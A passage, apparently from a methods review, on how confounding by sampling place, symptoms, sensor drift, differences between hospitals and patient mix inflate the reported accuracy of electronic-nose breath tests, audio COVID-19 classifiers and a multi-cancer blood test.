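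In Maastricht, the sampling place could account for the whole result. If all the uninfected people were at the clinic and 28 of the 57 infected people were on the nursing unit, a model that detected only the place would match the AUC of 0.74. Wintjens and colleagues also note that alcohol near the device disturbs the sensor, so a difference in the use of hand gel might reveal the place. But if nearly all the infected people were on the unit, a model that detected the place well would have scored close to 1. At 0.74, the model was detecting the place, the disease or both rather poorly. The carbon filter in the mouthpiece may have removed most of the room air.

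In the Wuhan study, the AUC was 0.97 for COVID-19 against other lung infections but only 0.81 against healthy people. This is odd, because a test that responds to a sick lung should separate COVID-19 patients more easily from healthy people than from people with other lung infections. The other infections may have a distinctive smell, or the two groups of patients may have differed in treatment or surroundings. The Wuhan team also sampled some patients again after they recovered, and the AUC between the first and second samples was 0.87 (0.67 to 1.00). Comparing people with themselves removes the effects of age, sex and most lasting habits, but not the effects of treatment or the room, which may both have changed by the time a patient had recovered.

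Several other differences could explain the contrast with Tel Aviv. Snitz and colleagues think the other groups probably had better devices and sampling methods. Their own device was a generic eNose that drew air from the nostril instead of the lungs, three of its ten sensors never responded, and its disinfected valves gave off a smell. More than half of the infected drivers had no symptoms, whereas the Wuhan patients were in intensive care and may have had a much stronger disease signal. The Maastricht team tried many combinations of preprocessing and network design to optimise the result, which tends to raise a cross-validated AUC.

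Chance may also explain part of the gap of 0.16 between Maastricht and Tel Aviv. By the method used earlier for falls in AUC, its interval is about 0.02 to 0.30, so the true gap could be trivial. To separate these explanations, someone would have to run the better devices at a single station, or run one device both ways. The comparison is a good reason to suspect confounding, but weak evidence of how much there was.

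### The UK study of coughs and speech

A much larger study measured the effect of confounding directly, using sound rather than breath. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) counted 93 papers that reported promising results from models trained to detect COVID-19 from recordings of people coughing, breathing or speaking. Of these, 44 reported an AUC or a similar score above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues then collected recordings from 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had a positive PCR test.

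Some volunteers came from REACT, a survey that invited a random sample of the population. Others came from Test and Trace, the national testing service, which tested most people because they had reported symptoms. Each volunteer recorded one cough, three coughs in a row, three sharp breaths out, and the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea".

This recruitment made symptoms much more strongly associated with infection than they are in ordinary life. Among the volunteers, 96% of infected people had at least one symptom, compared with 27% of uninfected people, so the single question "do you have any symptoms?" had an AUC of 0.85. In a general population where 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms, the same question has an AUC of about 0.73.

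The extra association comes from how people entered the study. Infected people mostly joined because they had felt ill and gone for a test, so almost none of them lacked symptoms. The random survey supplied many uninfected people without symptoms. In such a sample, even a symptom that COVID-19 does not cause can become a marker of infection if it led people to get tested.

To break the link, the team matched infected people with uninfected ones. They sorted people by recruitment channel, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no answers: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, blocked or runny nose, and any symptom at all (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022, the study's preprint). For each combination, they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. This left 907 of each in the matched test set, where the symptom question had an AUC of exactly 0.50.

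| People tested | AUC, spoken sentence | AUC, single cough |
|---|---|---|
| A random split of all volunteers | 0.846 | 0.790 |
| A set with held-out places, ethnic groups and first languages | 0.800 | 0.742 |
| People who joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.818 | 0.768 |
| Matched people | 0.619 | 0.561 |
| Matched people who joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.621 | 0.559 |

*The model in the top row had a larger training set than the model in the other rows.*

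The AUC for the sentence stayed at 0.80 or above when the team tested on other places or later months, because recruitment worked much the same way. A researcher who relied on temporal validation would have seen an AUC of 0.818 and concluded that the model was sound. The AUC fell to about 0.62 only after matching.

Even the AUC of 0.62 may not be due to the sound of COVID-19. In an exploratory analysis, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's sound features with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should have removed any sound unique to infection, yet a simpler model's AUC only fell from 0.60 to 0.55. They suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as background noise or an unreported symptom, explains part of the remaining performance, but they call these results inconclusive.

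Matching on symptoms also removes some real effects of the disease from the comparison. COVID-19 causes coughs, so a model that detects a cough is detecting an effect of the disease. But a questionnaire can record a cough without any AI, so the team tested whether the audio recording adds anything. They built a test set that resembled the general population and compared the audio model with a simple model that used symptoms and facts such as age and gender. The audio model had an AUC of 0.733, the symptom model 0.757, and the two combined 0.787.

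The gain of 0.03 is too large to be due to chance in a sample of this size, so the title's phrase "no evidence of improved" screening fits the audio model alone better than the combination. The gain might not last, though, because it could come from the same unmeasured confounders. On an outside dataset from *Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2022), the symptom model scored 0.81, Coppock's audio model 0.68 and Han's audio model 0.66.

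### Checks for confounding

Developers can first train a model on only the facts that should not matter, such as age, sex, hospital, room and date, and see how well it predicts the diagnosis. If it does nearly as well as the breath model, the breath model's result is weak evidence of a disease signal. Poddiakov and colleagues ran this kind of check on their Moscow data, using only age. In the Maastricht study, 38.6% of infected people were women, compared with 16.7% of the others, so sex alone would give an AUC of 0.61.

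A high score on this check shows that the breath model could have used these facts, not that it did. In Maastricht, the eNose score still predicted infection after Wintjens and colleagues adjusted for sex and four symptoms, so those five facts do not fully explain the prediction. The team did not adjust for place. A low score rules out only recorded facts as confounders.

The reverse check is to test whether breath data can predict the confounder in people without the disease. Principe and colleagues did this for smoking in healthy volunteers. If a model cannot tell healthy smokers from healthy non-smokers using breath data, the chemicals in smoke are unlikely to drive a cancer model's predictions. Smoking could still affect those predictions through lung damage, which healthy volunteers lack.

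Matching is stronger because it tests the breath model itself, but it leaves less data. In the ward example, only 26% of the pairs compare two people from the same place, and the clinic has ten patients. In Wuhan, if every patient was in intensive care and every control was elsewhere, nobody can be matched, and no statistical adjustment can make up for that. Coppock and colleagues recommend planning for this at recruitment, when a team can still look for controls who resemble the patients. Matching also works only for what the team measured, and small breath studies soon have too few people to match, because six yes-or-no answers can create up to 64 groups even before sorting by age.

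Breath studies can use room air for a check that audio studies lack. The team records the air beside each person just before the breath test, labels that sample with the person's diagnosis, and trains the same kind of model on the room air alone. Room air should not predict cancer, so the AUC should be about 0.5. In the ward example it would be 0.85. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. The SpiroNose already has a second set of sensors for room air, so anyone with its raw data could run the check without sampling new patients. The check would also detect sensor drift if patients and controls were tested in different months.

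A room-air AUC of 0.5 does not rule out confounding by food, medicines or compounds the patient inhaled elsewhere, such as at home, at work or in another ward. An AUC well above 0.5 does not prove the breath model wrong, because room air can differ without changing the breath, as in Hewitt's experiment.

Subtracting the compounds in room air from those in the breath does not reliably correct for contamination. *Effects of a Volatile Organic Compound Filter on Breath Profiles* points out that subtraction ignores how the lungs take up and release gases, and cites work in which it gave inconsistent results. Supplying clean air is also imperfect. In one experiment that Hewitt and colleagues cite, breathing synthetic air lowered the levels of 39 compounds and raised those of 29 others. In intensive care, the gas supplied to patients may also contaminate breath samples. Hüppe, Lorenz and colleagues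 (2017), in *Volatile organic compounds in ventilated critical care patients*, set out to measure the background compounds in gas from ventilators, cylinders and hospital pipes because nobody knew how much these contributed to breath samples.

### Whether varied training data solves the problem

Some developers argue against trying to remove confounders. *Confounding Factors in Breath Analysis* (2026), a statement by Breathomix, which makes the SpiroNose, accepts that fasting and strict exclusions are suitable when searching for individual compounds. But because patients in a clinic may have eaten, smoked or taken medicines, the company prefers to train on large, varied groups of them, drop the patterns that fail in some subgroups or settings, and test the remaining patterns at other hospitals, in other populations and on other devices.

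Pooling data from hospitals that sample people differently can cancel out a confounder. If half of the hospitals sample 90% of their patients and 20% of their controls on a ward, and the other half sample 20% of their patients and 90% of their controls there, then 55% of each group is sampled on a ward overall. Ward air no longer predicts the diagnosis in the pooled data, so a model is less likely to learn to use it. A flexible model that can tell the hospitals apart could still learn a separate rule for each. The SpiroNose's results on lung scarring at hospitals outside its training data suggest that the approach can work.

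A larger sample does not guarantee that the confounder varies independently of the disease, which is what reduces confounding. If every hospital samples its patients on wards and its controls in clinics, the same association will appear even across a thousand hospitals, and a model can learn whatever wards have in common. Breathomix states that in larger datasets factors such as smoking and medication become "statistically represented". Such factors were well represented in Coppock's data too, but the audio model still relied mostly on symptoms, even with tens of thousands of people in training. Breathomix rightly calls external validation the decisive test, but it will not reveal the confounding if the new hospitals recruit in the same way as the old ones.

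The more dependable remedy is to recruit as the Tel Aviv team did, by sampling everyone who arrives for a diagnosis, in the same place and before anyone knows the result. This breaks the link between the disease and the room, the bag, the nurse and the hospital's food. Age, smoking and earlier treatment can still differ between people with and without the disease, so the breath test must also outperform a model built from those facts. This design requires many volunteers when few people have the disease. At the drive-through, 5.4% were infected, so finding 100 infected people would have taken about 1,850 volunteers, whereas a hospital ward can supply 100 patients in a few weeks.

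## Differences between hospitals and changes in the sensor

A breath test can fail at a second hospital even if it detects a real sign of disease and its developers recruited all participants in the same way. The air and the patients are different there, and the hospital often uses a different copy of the device. Sensors also age, so their readings can change even at the first hospital.

### Three kinds of shift

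Let x be a person's sensor readings and y the diagnosis, where y = 1 means disease. A model uses its training data to estimate P(y = 1 | x), the chance of disease given the readings. Statisticians distinguish three ways new data can differ from the training data.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but P(y | x) stays the same. A hospital with more heavy smokers, for example, may produce readings that were rare in training, but each reading still carries the same chance of cancer. In label shift, the share of people with the disease, P(y), changes, but the distribution of readings within the sick and healthy groups stays the same. This happens when a test moves from a cancer clinic to screening. In concept shift, the link between readings and disease changes, so the same readings now indicate a different diagnosis.

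A hospital can detect a change in P(x), the distribution of sensor readings, by comparing its readings with the training data, but it also needs the patients' diagnoses to detect a change in P(y | x), the probability of a diagnosis given a reading.

Sensor drift usually changes both the distribution of readings, P(x), and the chance of disease given a reading. Suppose a sensor that used to read 160 for a certain breath now reads 180. This shifts the readings, so P(x) changes. But a reading of 180 used to come from a different breath, with a different chance of disease, so the model's rule is now wrong for that reading.

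### What a constant offset does to the score

Many models calculate a score as a weighted sum of the sensor readings, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ. If each sensor i reads too high by a constant bᵢ, everyone's score rises by the same amount, w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ. The AUC does not change, but the old cut-off is in the wrong place, as in the earlier example where every score was 0.3 higher.

Suppose the scores of patients and of controls each have a standard deviation of 1, and patients score 1.73 higher on average. The AUC is then 0.89. With a cut-off halfway between the two averages, sensitivity and specificity are both 81%. If the sensors' offsets raise every score by 1, sensitivity rises to 97% and specificity drops to 45%, while the AUC stays at 0.89. Raising the cut-off by 1 returns sensitivity and specificity to 81%.

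An offset that is the same for everyone therefore always pushes sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. If both fall, or if the AUC falls, there is another cause. Some sensors may have lost more of their response than others, which in effect changes the weights. Or the offset may vary from person to person because the sensors drifted during the study. If the offset varies with a standard deviation of 1 in the example above, the AUC drops to Φ(1.73/2) ≈ 0.81.

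The argument is weaker for neural networks and other models that aren't simple sums. For example, a model might score people by the ratio of two sensor readings. If one person's readings are 2 and 1, and another's are 6 and 4, their ratios are 2 and 1.5. If the second sensor then reads 2 too high, the ratios become 0.67 and 1, which reverses the order of the two people.

### The Taiwanese lung-cancer model

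The eNose model from Hsin-Chu lost far more performance in Taipei than an offset in its score could explain. Lee and colleagues recruited 231 people between 2019 and 2022: 118 with lung cancer, 87 with other lung diseases and 26 who were healthy. Of these, 168 came from Hsin-Chu and 63 from Taipei. The team trained the model on the first 118 people from Hsin-Chu and tested it on the next 50.

On those 50 people, sensitivity was 0.90 and specificity 0.83. In Taipei both were 0.43, and the model classified 27 of the 63 people correctly, whereas declaring everyone free of cancer would have been correct for 35. The AUC fell by 0.28, from 0.89 to 0.61. The published confidence interval for the first AUC (0.84 to 0.93) looks too narrow for 50 people. A standard formula gives about 0.79 to 0.99, which puts the fall between 0.11 and 0.45. That is still too large a fall to be due to chance.

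The team then swapped the training and test hospitals. A model trained in Taipei had an AUC of 0.91 on other people from Taipei and 0.56 on people from Hsin-Chu, so the problem was not limited to one hospital's training data.

When the breathprints were plotted along the main directions in which they varied, the two hospitals formed separate clusters, and people with and without cancer were mixed within each cluster. Whatever differed between the hospitals affected the readings more than cancer did, which gives a clue to the cause.

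The plot can't separate the effect of the air from the effects of the device or the patients. In the conference paper *Deep neural network of E-nose sensor for lung cancer classification*, Kao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), members of the same group, used data from several devices and clinical settings and warned that different sensors can respond differently to the same patient's breath. The patients also differed. COPD affected 11% of the training group and 25% of the Taipei group, and adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, made up 78% of the cancers in Hsin-Chu but 54% in Taipei.

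### Augmentation and fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues tried two fixes, augmentation and fine-tuning. Augmentation adds altered copies of the training data so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. Fine-tuning continues training on data from a few people from the new hospital, in this case ten.

One of the two augmentation methods comes from *Enhancing Pseudo Label Quality for Semi-Supervised Domain-Generalized Medical Image Segmentation* (Yao, Hu and Li, 2022), a paper on heart and spinal-cord scans. A Fourier transform splits an image into patterns from broad to fine, with an amplitude for each pattern's strength and a phase for its position. The method blends the broad-pattern amplitudes of one image with those of another, keeps the first image's phases, and transforms the result back into an image. In a breathprint laid out as an image, the broadest pattern is the overall level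 of the readings, so a network trained on these blends should depend less on that level. The other method adds random noise to the breathprint and shifts it backwards.

The table gives the results in Taipei, with the numbers of people worked back from the published percentages.

| Version of the model | AUC (95% interval) | Cancers flagged | Controls cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.61 (0.47–0.76) | 12 of 28 | 15 of 35 |
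| Fine-tuning only | 0.83 (0.72–0.94) | 18 of 23 | 18 of 30 |
| Fourier augmentation | 0.89 (0.81–0.97) | 23 of 28 | 24 of 35 |
| Noise and shift | 0.90 (0.83–0.98) | 23 of 28 | 24 of 35 |
| Fourier augmentation and fine-tuning | 0.95 (0.89–1.00) | 21 of 23 | 23 of 30 |
| Noise and shift, and fine-tuning | 0.95 (0.90–1.00) | 21 of 23 | 23 of 30 |

According to the article's methods, the augmentation used no data from Taipei. The team applied it only to the training portion of the Hsin-Chu data, adding one altered breathprint for each real one. Yao and colleagues likewise blend only images from the training hospitals. They call this domain generalisation, which uses nothing from the new site, as opposed to domain adaptation, which uses some of the new site's data.

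The gain is still surprisingly large. Yao and colleagues trained on scans from several scanners or hospitals and tested on another, so their blends mixed the styles of different sites. Lee and colleagues had only one training hospital, and blending breathprints from two people in Hsin-Chu can't reproduce the effects of the air or the device in Taipei. Yet altered copies of 118 breathprints closed the entire gap between the hospitals and raised the AUC more than real samples from Taipei did. Perhaps the original network relied on small details of the signal, and training on copies altered in any way would have made it ignore them.

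Repeated testing may also explain part of the gain, since the table lists scores for six versions of the model on the same Taipei group. The 0.89 and 0.90 are external results for the augmented models only if the team fixed the amount of noise, the size of the shift and the other settings before scoring anyone from Taipei. If it adjusted them after seeing the 0.61, the Taipei group became part of the development data, and an external test would require data from a third hospital.

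Fine-tuning uses data from the new hospital. Judging by the numbers left for testing, five of the ten people used had cancer and five didn't, and the team rightly kept them out of the test. The 0.95 therefore validates the procedure of training a model at one hospital, collecting data from ten people with known diagnoses at the next, and adjusting the model before using it there. It doesn't validate the original model or show that the adjusted model would work at a third hospital without data from ten more people there.

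Ten people are enough to correct a simple shift, because the standard error of their average reading is only about a third of the spread between people, but far too few to relearn how 3,584 inputs relate to cancer. A different ten people might have given a different result, which the team could have checked by repeating the adjustment with many random sets of ten. The team tried using 20 people and saw only a marginal improvement.

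When the training and test hospitals were swapped, augmentation and fine-tuning together raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.84, compared with 0.95 before the swap. The 0.84 is the more cautious figure to plan with because the Hsin-Chu test group was about three times as large, although the model also had fewer people to learn from.

Even the best version was tested on an easier task than it would face in a clinic. It correctly ruled out cancer in all the healthy controls but in only 67% (14 of 21) of the controls with another lung disease, whom a doctor would find hard to tell from cancer patients. Of the 23 cancer patients tested, 15 were at stage IV, the most advanced, and only two were at stage I or II. Seventeen were already receiving treatment, so the model may partly have detected the drugs. It flagged five of the six who had not started treatment, but six people are too few to show whether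 the drugs affected the results.

### How much sensors drift

Sensor readings also change when a device stays in one place. In *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025) measured three chemicals for a year with 62 metal-oxide sensors in a laboratory. They fed the device clean air from a cylinder, kept the humidity between about 70% and 82%, and flushed the sensors for 24 hours before each day's measurements. Within a day, the clean-air readings varied by 0.4% to 1.2%, depending on the sensor. Over the year they varied by 26% to 41%, more than 20 times as much.

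Wörner and colleagues distinguish first-order drift, which comes from the sensor itself as its material ages or chemicals poison it, from second-order drift, which comes from surroundings such as temperature and humidity. These surroundings can vary with the season and time of day. *On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose*, which followed a metal-oxide array from 2009 to 2017, found yearly and daily cycles on top of the long-term trend. A model trained only in winter has no data from the summer half of the yearly cycle.

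The resulting loss of accuracy depends on the task. One public benchmark has 13,910 recordings of six gases, made over 36 months. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on nine of the benchmark's ten time periods and tested on the tenth has an accuracy between 0.85 and 0.89. Accuracy was close to 1 on the paper's own data, but the researchers could not establish that those recordings came from independent sessions. The benchmark's recordings are of single gases in a laboratory, which should be much easier to tell apart than the breath of people with and without a disease.

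Drift can also make a test look better than it is. In a second public benchmark, researchers released different gases at different times over 16 months. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (2021) found that the sensors' baseline could identify a gas before its release, because the baseline changed with the date and the gases were tested on different dates. At least 17 publications had used this dataset to compare algorithms, and their accuracy figures are probably far too high. A hospital that recruits its patients in spring and its controls in autumn creates the same problem.

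Measuring samples in random order prevents this, though the drift still adds noise. Bosch, de Menezes and colleagues (2022), in *Electronic Nose Sensor Drift Affects Diagnostic Reliability and Accuracy of Disease-Specific Algorithms*, used a 32-sensor eNose on stool samples from 63 people with inflammatory bowel disease and 63 matched controls. A technician who did not know the diagnoses measured the samples in random order over four consecutive days. Readings were at or below average on the first two days and at or above average on the last two, whatever the person's disease or diet. No sensor's readings differed significantly between patients and controls until the team corrected for the measurement date, after which six sensors' readings did.

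A model using those six sensors had an accuracy of 0.68. That figure is probably too high, because the team chose the sensors using the whole group's data before cross-validating. The correction would also be hard to use in a clinic. Bosch and colleagues had not measured blank samples of filtered air, so they estimated each day's drift from the controls. To correct a new patient's sample on a fifth day, they would need to measure samples that same day from people known to be healthy.

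### Thirteen weeks in Moscow

The Moscow data provide the largest public test of drift on patients' breath. Poddiakov and colleagues sampled 1,234 people with a 17-sensor device: 256 healthy people and 100 to 138 with each of eight diseases. For each disease, the models had to separate the patients from everybody else. In their Breath-Dx benchmark, they compared ten methods, several with more than one set of features.

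A model trained to measure drift predicted the day of the study (1 to 71) from the raw sensor data with a median error of two to three days. Guessing the middle day every time would give a median error of about 18 days if the samples were spread evenly.

This is strong evidence that the readings changed over time, but the exact error is less certain. The team trained the model "on the full dataset" and describes no held-out people, so the error may have been measured on the training data and could be higher for new people. Different groups of patients also came in different weeks, and the last two weeks took place at another hospital, so a model could partly predict the day from the patients or the building. But the prediction relied mainly on the sensors' baseline, which fits drift better than disease.

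Poddiakov and colleagues describe the fall of 0.05 to 0.12 in AUC on separate weeks as an average across diseases and methods, but they report only four pairs of results.

| Group | Method | Random split | Separate weeks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | InceptionTime | 0.812 | 0.746 | 0.066 |
| Hepatitis | CatBoost | 0.751 | 0.698 | 0.053 |
| COPD | Graphormer | 0.831 | 0.767 | 0.064 |
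| Healthy | CNN | 0.674 | 0.600 | 0.074 |

These four falls lie between 0.05 and 0.07, and no printed result supports the upper figure of 0.12. That figure could still be right, because for the three diseases the table shows whichever method scored highest on the separate weeks, and choosing methods that way favours small falls. Each fall is also uncertain, so the four together are better evidence of a decline than any one alone. Even if all 1,234 people had taken part in both lung-cancer tests, the interval around the fall of 0.066 would be roughly ±0.08, treating the two results as independent.

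The highest scores on separate weeks are partly the result of trying many combinations and picking the best. For COPD, the researchers scored 19 combinations of method and features. Graphormer reached 0.767, but 16 of the 19 scored below 0.5. Someone who had picked a method beforehand would most likely have got nothing useful.

In eight of the nine tasks, including diabetes, the model trained on weeks that came after its test weeks, even though the article describes a setting in which the model "cannot learn from future data". The lung-cancer model, for instance, was tested on weeks 8 to 10 and trained on the weeks before and after. Drift is easier to handle with data from both before and after the test period, so performance could fall further in a clinic, where a model would have only earlier data.

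The mix of people was also different in the test weeks. Age alone identified the healthy group with an AUC of 0.967 in those weeks, while the average ages and spreads in the whole cohort imply an AUC of only about 0.76, so the test weeks probably included unusually many older patients. Part of any difference between the random and separate-week results may therefore come from the patients rather than the sensors.

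One result looks like a change in the link between readings and disease. Logistic regression, the simplest method in the benchmark, had an AUC of 0.302 for fatty liver disease. A useless model would score about 0.5, so this one ranked people in the wrong order fairly consistently, and reversing its rankings would give 0.698. This could happen if, in the training weeks, liver patients had mostly come when the sensor's baseline was high, but in the test weeks they had mostly come when it was low. Reversing the model after seeing the result would not fix it, because nobody could know in advance which direction the link would take in the next few weeks.

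### Age, sex and tuberculosis

The Moscow team helpfully published how well age and sex performed without any breath data. For lung cancer, the highest breath AUC was 0.746, but age and sex alone reached 0.729, so there is little sign that breath added anything. The evidence that breath helps is stronger for COPD (0.767 against 0.651), hepatitis (0.698 against 0.583) and fatty liver disease (0.686 against 0.447), although the breath figures are again the best of many.

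Tuberculosis is the hardest result to interpret because the article's text and results table are inconsistent. The text describes every method as near chance, with AUCs between 0.45 and 0.55. In the table, logistic regression reached 0.688, and several other methods were between 0.55 and 0.60. The logistic regression result also appears elsewhere in the same discussion that describes all methods as near chance.

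Poddiakov and colleagues suggest that the tuberculosis results were weak because treatment had made the patients' breath more normal. Differences between the hospitals could also explain them. All 118 tuberculosis patients came from a specialist hospital in weeks 12 and 13, along with some healthy controls, and everyone else came from the first hospital. A model trained on weeks 1 to 12 could do well by recognising the specialist hospital, since nearly everyone without tuberculosis was at the other one. This shortcut would also have worked on a randomly chosen test set, but it was useless in week 13, the test week, because everyone was at the specialist hospital. The weak results may therefore reflect the training data more than the difficulty of detecting tuberculosis from breath.

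The 0.688 isn't proof of a tuberculosis signal either. The logistic regression used the raw readings, including the baseline, which could have differed between patients and controls if the team sampled them on different days of that week. Age and sex alone reached 0.923. The article attributes the effect of age to the higher risk of tuberculosis in older people, but these patients averaged 41.9 years old, younger than every other group of patients in the study.

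### Calibration and reference gases

Calibration tries to undo drift without using any patients. The user measures clean air and a known reference gas from time to time, and rescales the readings so that both match their old values. Suppose a sensor read 100 in clean air and 200 in the reference gas in January, and 160 for a certain breath. By June it reads 120 in clean air and 180 in the reference gas. The same breath now reads 156, and rescaling gives

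100 + (156 − 120) × (200 − 100) / (180 − 120) = 160.

Subtracting the clean-air reading would not have been enough on its own, because the sensor had also lost 40% of its response. The result would still have fallen from 60 in January to 36 in June.

Scarlata and colleagues cite work in which carefully chosen reference gases restored the calibration of a whole array, even for compounds at low concentrations. *Application of Electronic-Nose Technologies and VOC-Biomarkers*, a review of eNoses for gut diseases, reports that many modern devices test themselves for drift and prompt the user to recalibrate. But rescaling a sensor's readings with a reference gas works only if the sensor has lost the same share of its response to every gas. If ageing has made it less sensitive to aldehydes than to ethanol, calibrating with ethanol will leave the aldehyde readings wrong. The reference gas should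 therefore resemble breath, including its moisture.

Software can also remove an offset and a loss of response without any reference gas, by scaling each person's curve to run from 0 to 1:

(x − lowest reading) / (highest reading − lowest reading).

Scaling each curve individually cancels out any shift or stretch that applies to all of a sensor's readings. Poddiakov and colleagues did this for many of their models, and three of those in the table of four pairs still lost accuracy on the separate weeks. Drift may have changed the shape of the curves as well as their level and height, or the patients may have differed. Scaling also discards how strongly each sensor responded, which could itself be a sign of disease.

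### Moving a model to another device

A new device poses much the same problem as an aged one. *Detection of Liver Dysfunction Using a Wearable Electronic Nose System* points out that manufacturers struggle to make metal-oxide sensors with nearly identical characteristics. Two devices of the same model can therefore give different readings for the same breath. In *A Novel Detection Framework via Drift Compensation for Inter-Board Differences*, Qian, Liu and colleagues treat the differences between sensor boards in a lung-cancer device as a form of drift and correct them in software.

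The most direct method is to measure the same gas mixtures on both devices and use the results to translate the new device's readings into the old one's. For two devices with 14 sensors each, like the one in Taiwan, a full translation calculates each old reading from all 14 new ones. This requires 210 numbers (14 × 14 weights and 14 offsets), which take at least 15 different mixtures to determine. If each sensor needs only its own offset and scale factor, the minimum is two mixtures. In practice, both approaches need more because the readings are noisy.

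Fine-tuning on local patients can correct more than this, including differences in the air and in the patients themselves, but it requires diagnoses. *Sensor Drift Compensation via Olfactory system and Reservoir Computing* (2026) notes that engineers often recalibrate with labelled samples from the new conditions because this reliably restores performance, but that having to collect the samples severely limits where the method can be used. Medical labels can take a long time to confirm. Lee and colleagues followed their controls for two years to make sure that none had lung cancer. A hospital's sensors could drift again while it waited for equally certain diagnoses for ten local people.

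Reference gases could also have shown what went wrong between Hsin-Chu and Taipei. If the same mixture had given different readings at the two hospitals, the devices would have been at least part of the cause, and a translation might have helped. If the readings had agreed while the patients' breathprints still formed two clusters, the cause would have been the air, the sampling or the patients, and calibrating the sensors would not have removed it. Swapping the two devices for a week would have been another way to find out.

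Any correction the developer chooses changes the scores, so it is part of the model. The developer has to settle the reference gases, the schedule and the calculation before the external test, and staff at the new hospital have to apply the correction as they would in ordinary use.

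## Patient mix, prevalence and cut-offs

A breath test can perform worse at a new clinic even when its sensors and model work as they did during development. Patients with the disease may be harder to distinguish from those without it, or so few patients may have the disease that most positive results are false.

### The spectrum effect

Telling a person with advanced lung cancer from a healthy volunteer is easier than telling a person with a small tumour from someone with another lung disease. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, call this kind of variation in accuracy between settings the spectrum effect.

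Suppose a model's scores average 0 in healthy volunteers and 3 in people with advanced cancer, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A cut-off of 1.5 gives 93% sensitivity and 93% specificity. A clinic then uses the model to separate early cancers, which average 2, from other lung diseases, which average 1. With the same cut-off, sensitivity and specificity both fall to 69%, and the AUC drops from 0.98 to 0.76. Moving the cut-off would reduce one error rate but increase the other.

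eNose results show the same pattern. The review *Electronic Nose as a Novel Method for Diagnosing Cancer* includes a 92-person study in which specificity for lung cancer was 100% against controls but 79% against people with other lung diseases. Sensitivity rose from 85% to 93%, so part of the drop may come from a different balance between the two kinds of error. The model of Lee and colleagues also did much worse on controls with lung disease than on healthy ones.

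Case-control studies recruit patients and controls separately, whereas cohort studies recruit everyone with a certain complaint and then find out who has the disease. To compare these designs across many tests, methodologists use the diagnostic odds ratio, which multiplies sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity) by specificity / (1 − specificity). A test with 80% for both has a ratio of 4 × 4 = 16. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies, in which case-control designs overestimated this ratio about threefold.

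Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*, repeated the comparison in 487 other studies. Those that set severe cases against healthy controls had an odds ratio 4.9 times as high as cohort studies, which would make the 80% test look like one with 90% sensitivity and specificity. But only five studies had this design, and the interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3. Other case-control studies had a ratio only 1.1 times as high as cohort studies (0.4 to 3.4). The problem may therefore be choosing extreme cases rather than recruiting cases and controls separately, but the intervals are too wide to be sure.

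The size of the effect also depends on the test. For one type of antibody test for the chikungunya virus, *Diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for the diagnosis of Chikungunya virus infection* reports a specificity of 99.3% in case-control studies and 96.1% in other designs, so false alarms were over five times as common in the other designs. But in *Clinical accuracy of instrument-based SARS-CoV-2 antigen diagnostic tests*, leaving out the case-control studies barely changed the results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis*, a review of models that detect dying bone in hip scans, found slightly higher accuracy in the four studies with diseased controls than in the eight with healthy ones.

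A COVID-19 antigen test detects a protein from the virus, which other illnesses don't produce. An eNose has no specific target, and different lung diseases may change the breath in similar ways, so breath tests are probably among the more vulnerable to changes in patient mix. *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Rutjes, 2005) accepts that extreme groups can be useful in early research, but recommends that any case-control study meant to measure clinical performance closely imitate a study of ordinary patients.

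### One blood test in different groups of people

GRAIL's Galleri blood test shows how much results can vary with the people tested. It looks for patterns in DNA fragments that suggest cancer somewhere in the body. *Understanding the Landscape of Multi-Cancer Detection Tests* describes its case-control validation. Jackson, Virdee and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Implications of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Testing*, followed up people referred by their family doctors with possible cancer symptoms. Vennells (2026), in *First papers published in major NHS cancer blood test trial*, summarises the results in people screened in England.

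| Who took the test | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,823 people with known cancer and 1,254 without | 51.5% | 99.5% | 99.6%* |
| 5,461 people referred with symptoms, using hospital records from the first nine months | 66.3% | 98.4% | 75.5% |
| The same 5,461 people, with two years of cancer-registry data added | 53%* | 99.0%* | 84.2% |
| Volunteers aged 50–77 in the screening trial | About 33% | Over 99.5% | About 50% |

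*An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the published counts.*

Sensitivity depends heavily on how advanced the cancers are. In the case-control study, the test detected 16.8% of stage I cancers, 40.4% of stage II, 77.0% of stage III and 90.1% of stage IV. If 10% of a group's cancers were stage I, 15% stage II, 25% stage III and 50% stage IV, overall sensitivity would be 72%. If those shares were instead 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, it would be 46%. The case-control study included all stages, which may be why its sensitivity was lower than in the referred patients, although case-control studies usually report higher sensitivity.

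Usher-Smith and colleagues write that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. Galleri's results changed in this way between referred patients and people being screened. Among people who feel well, those with cancer tend to have smaller tumours, and those without it have fewer other illnesses that could cause a false alarm.

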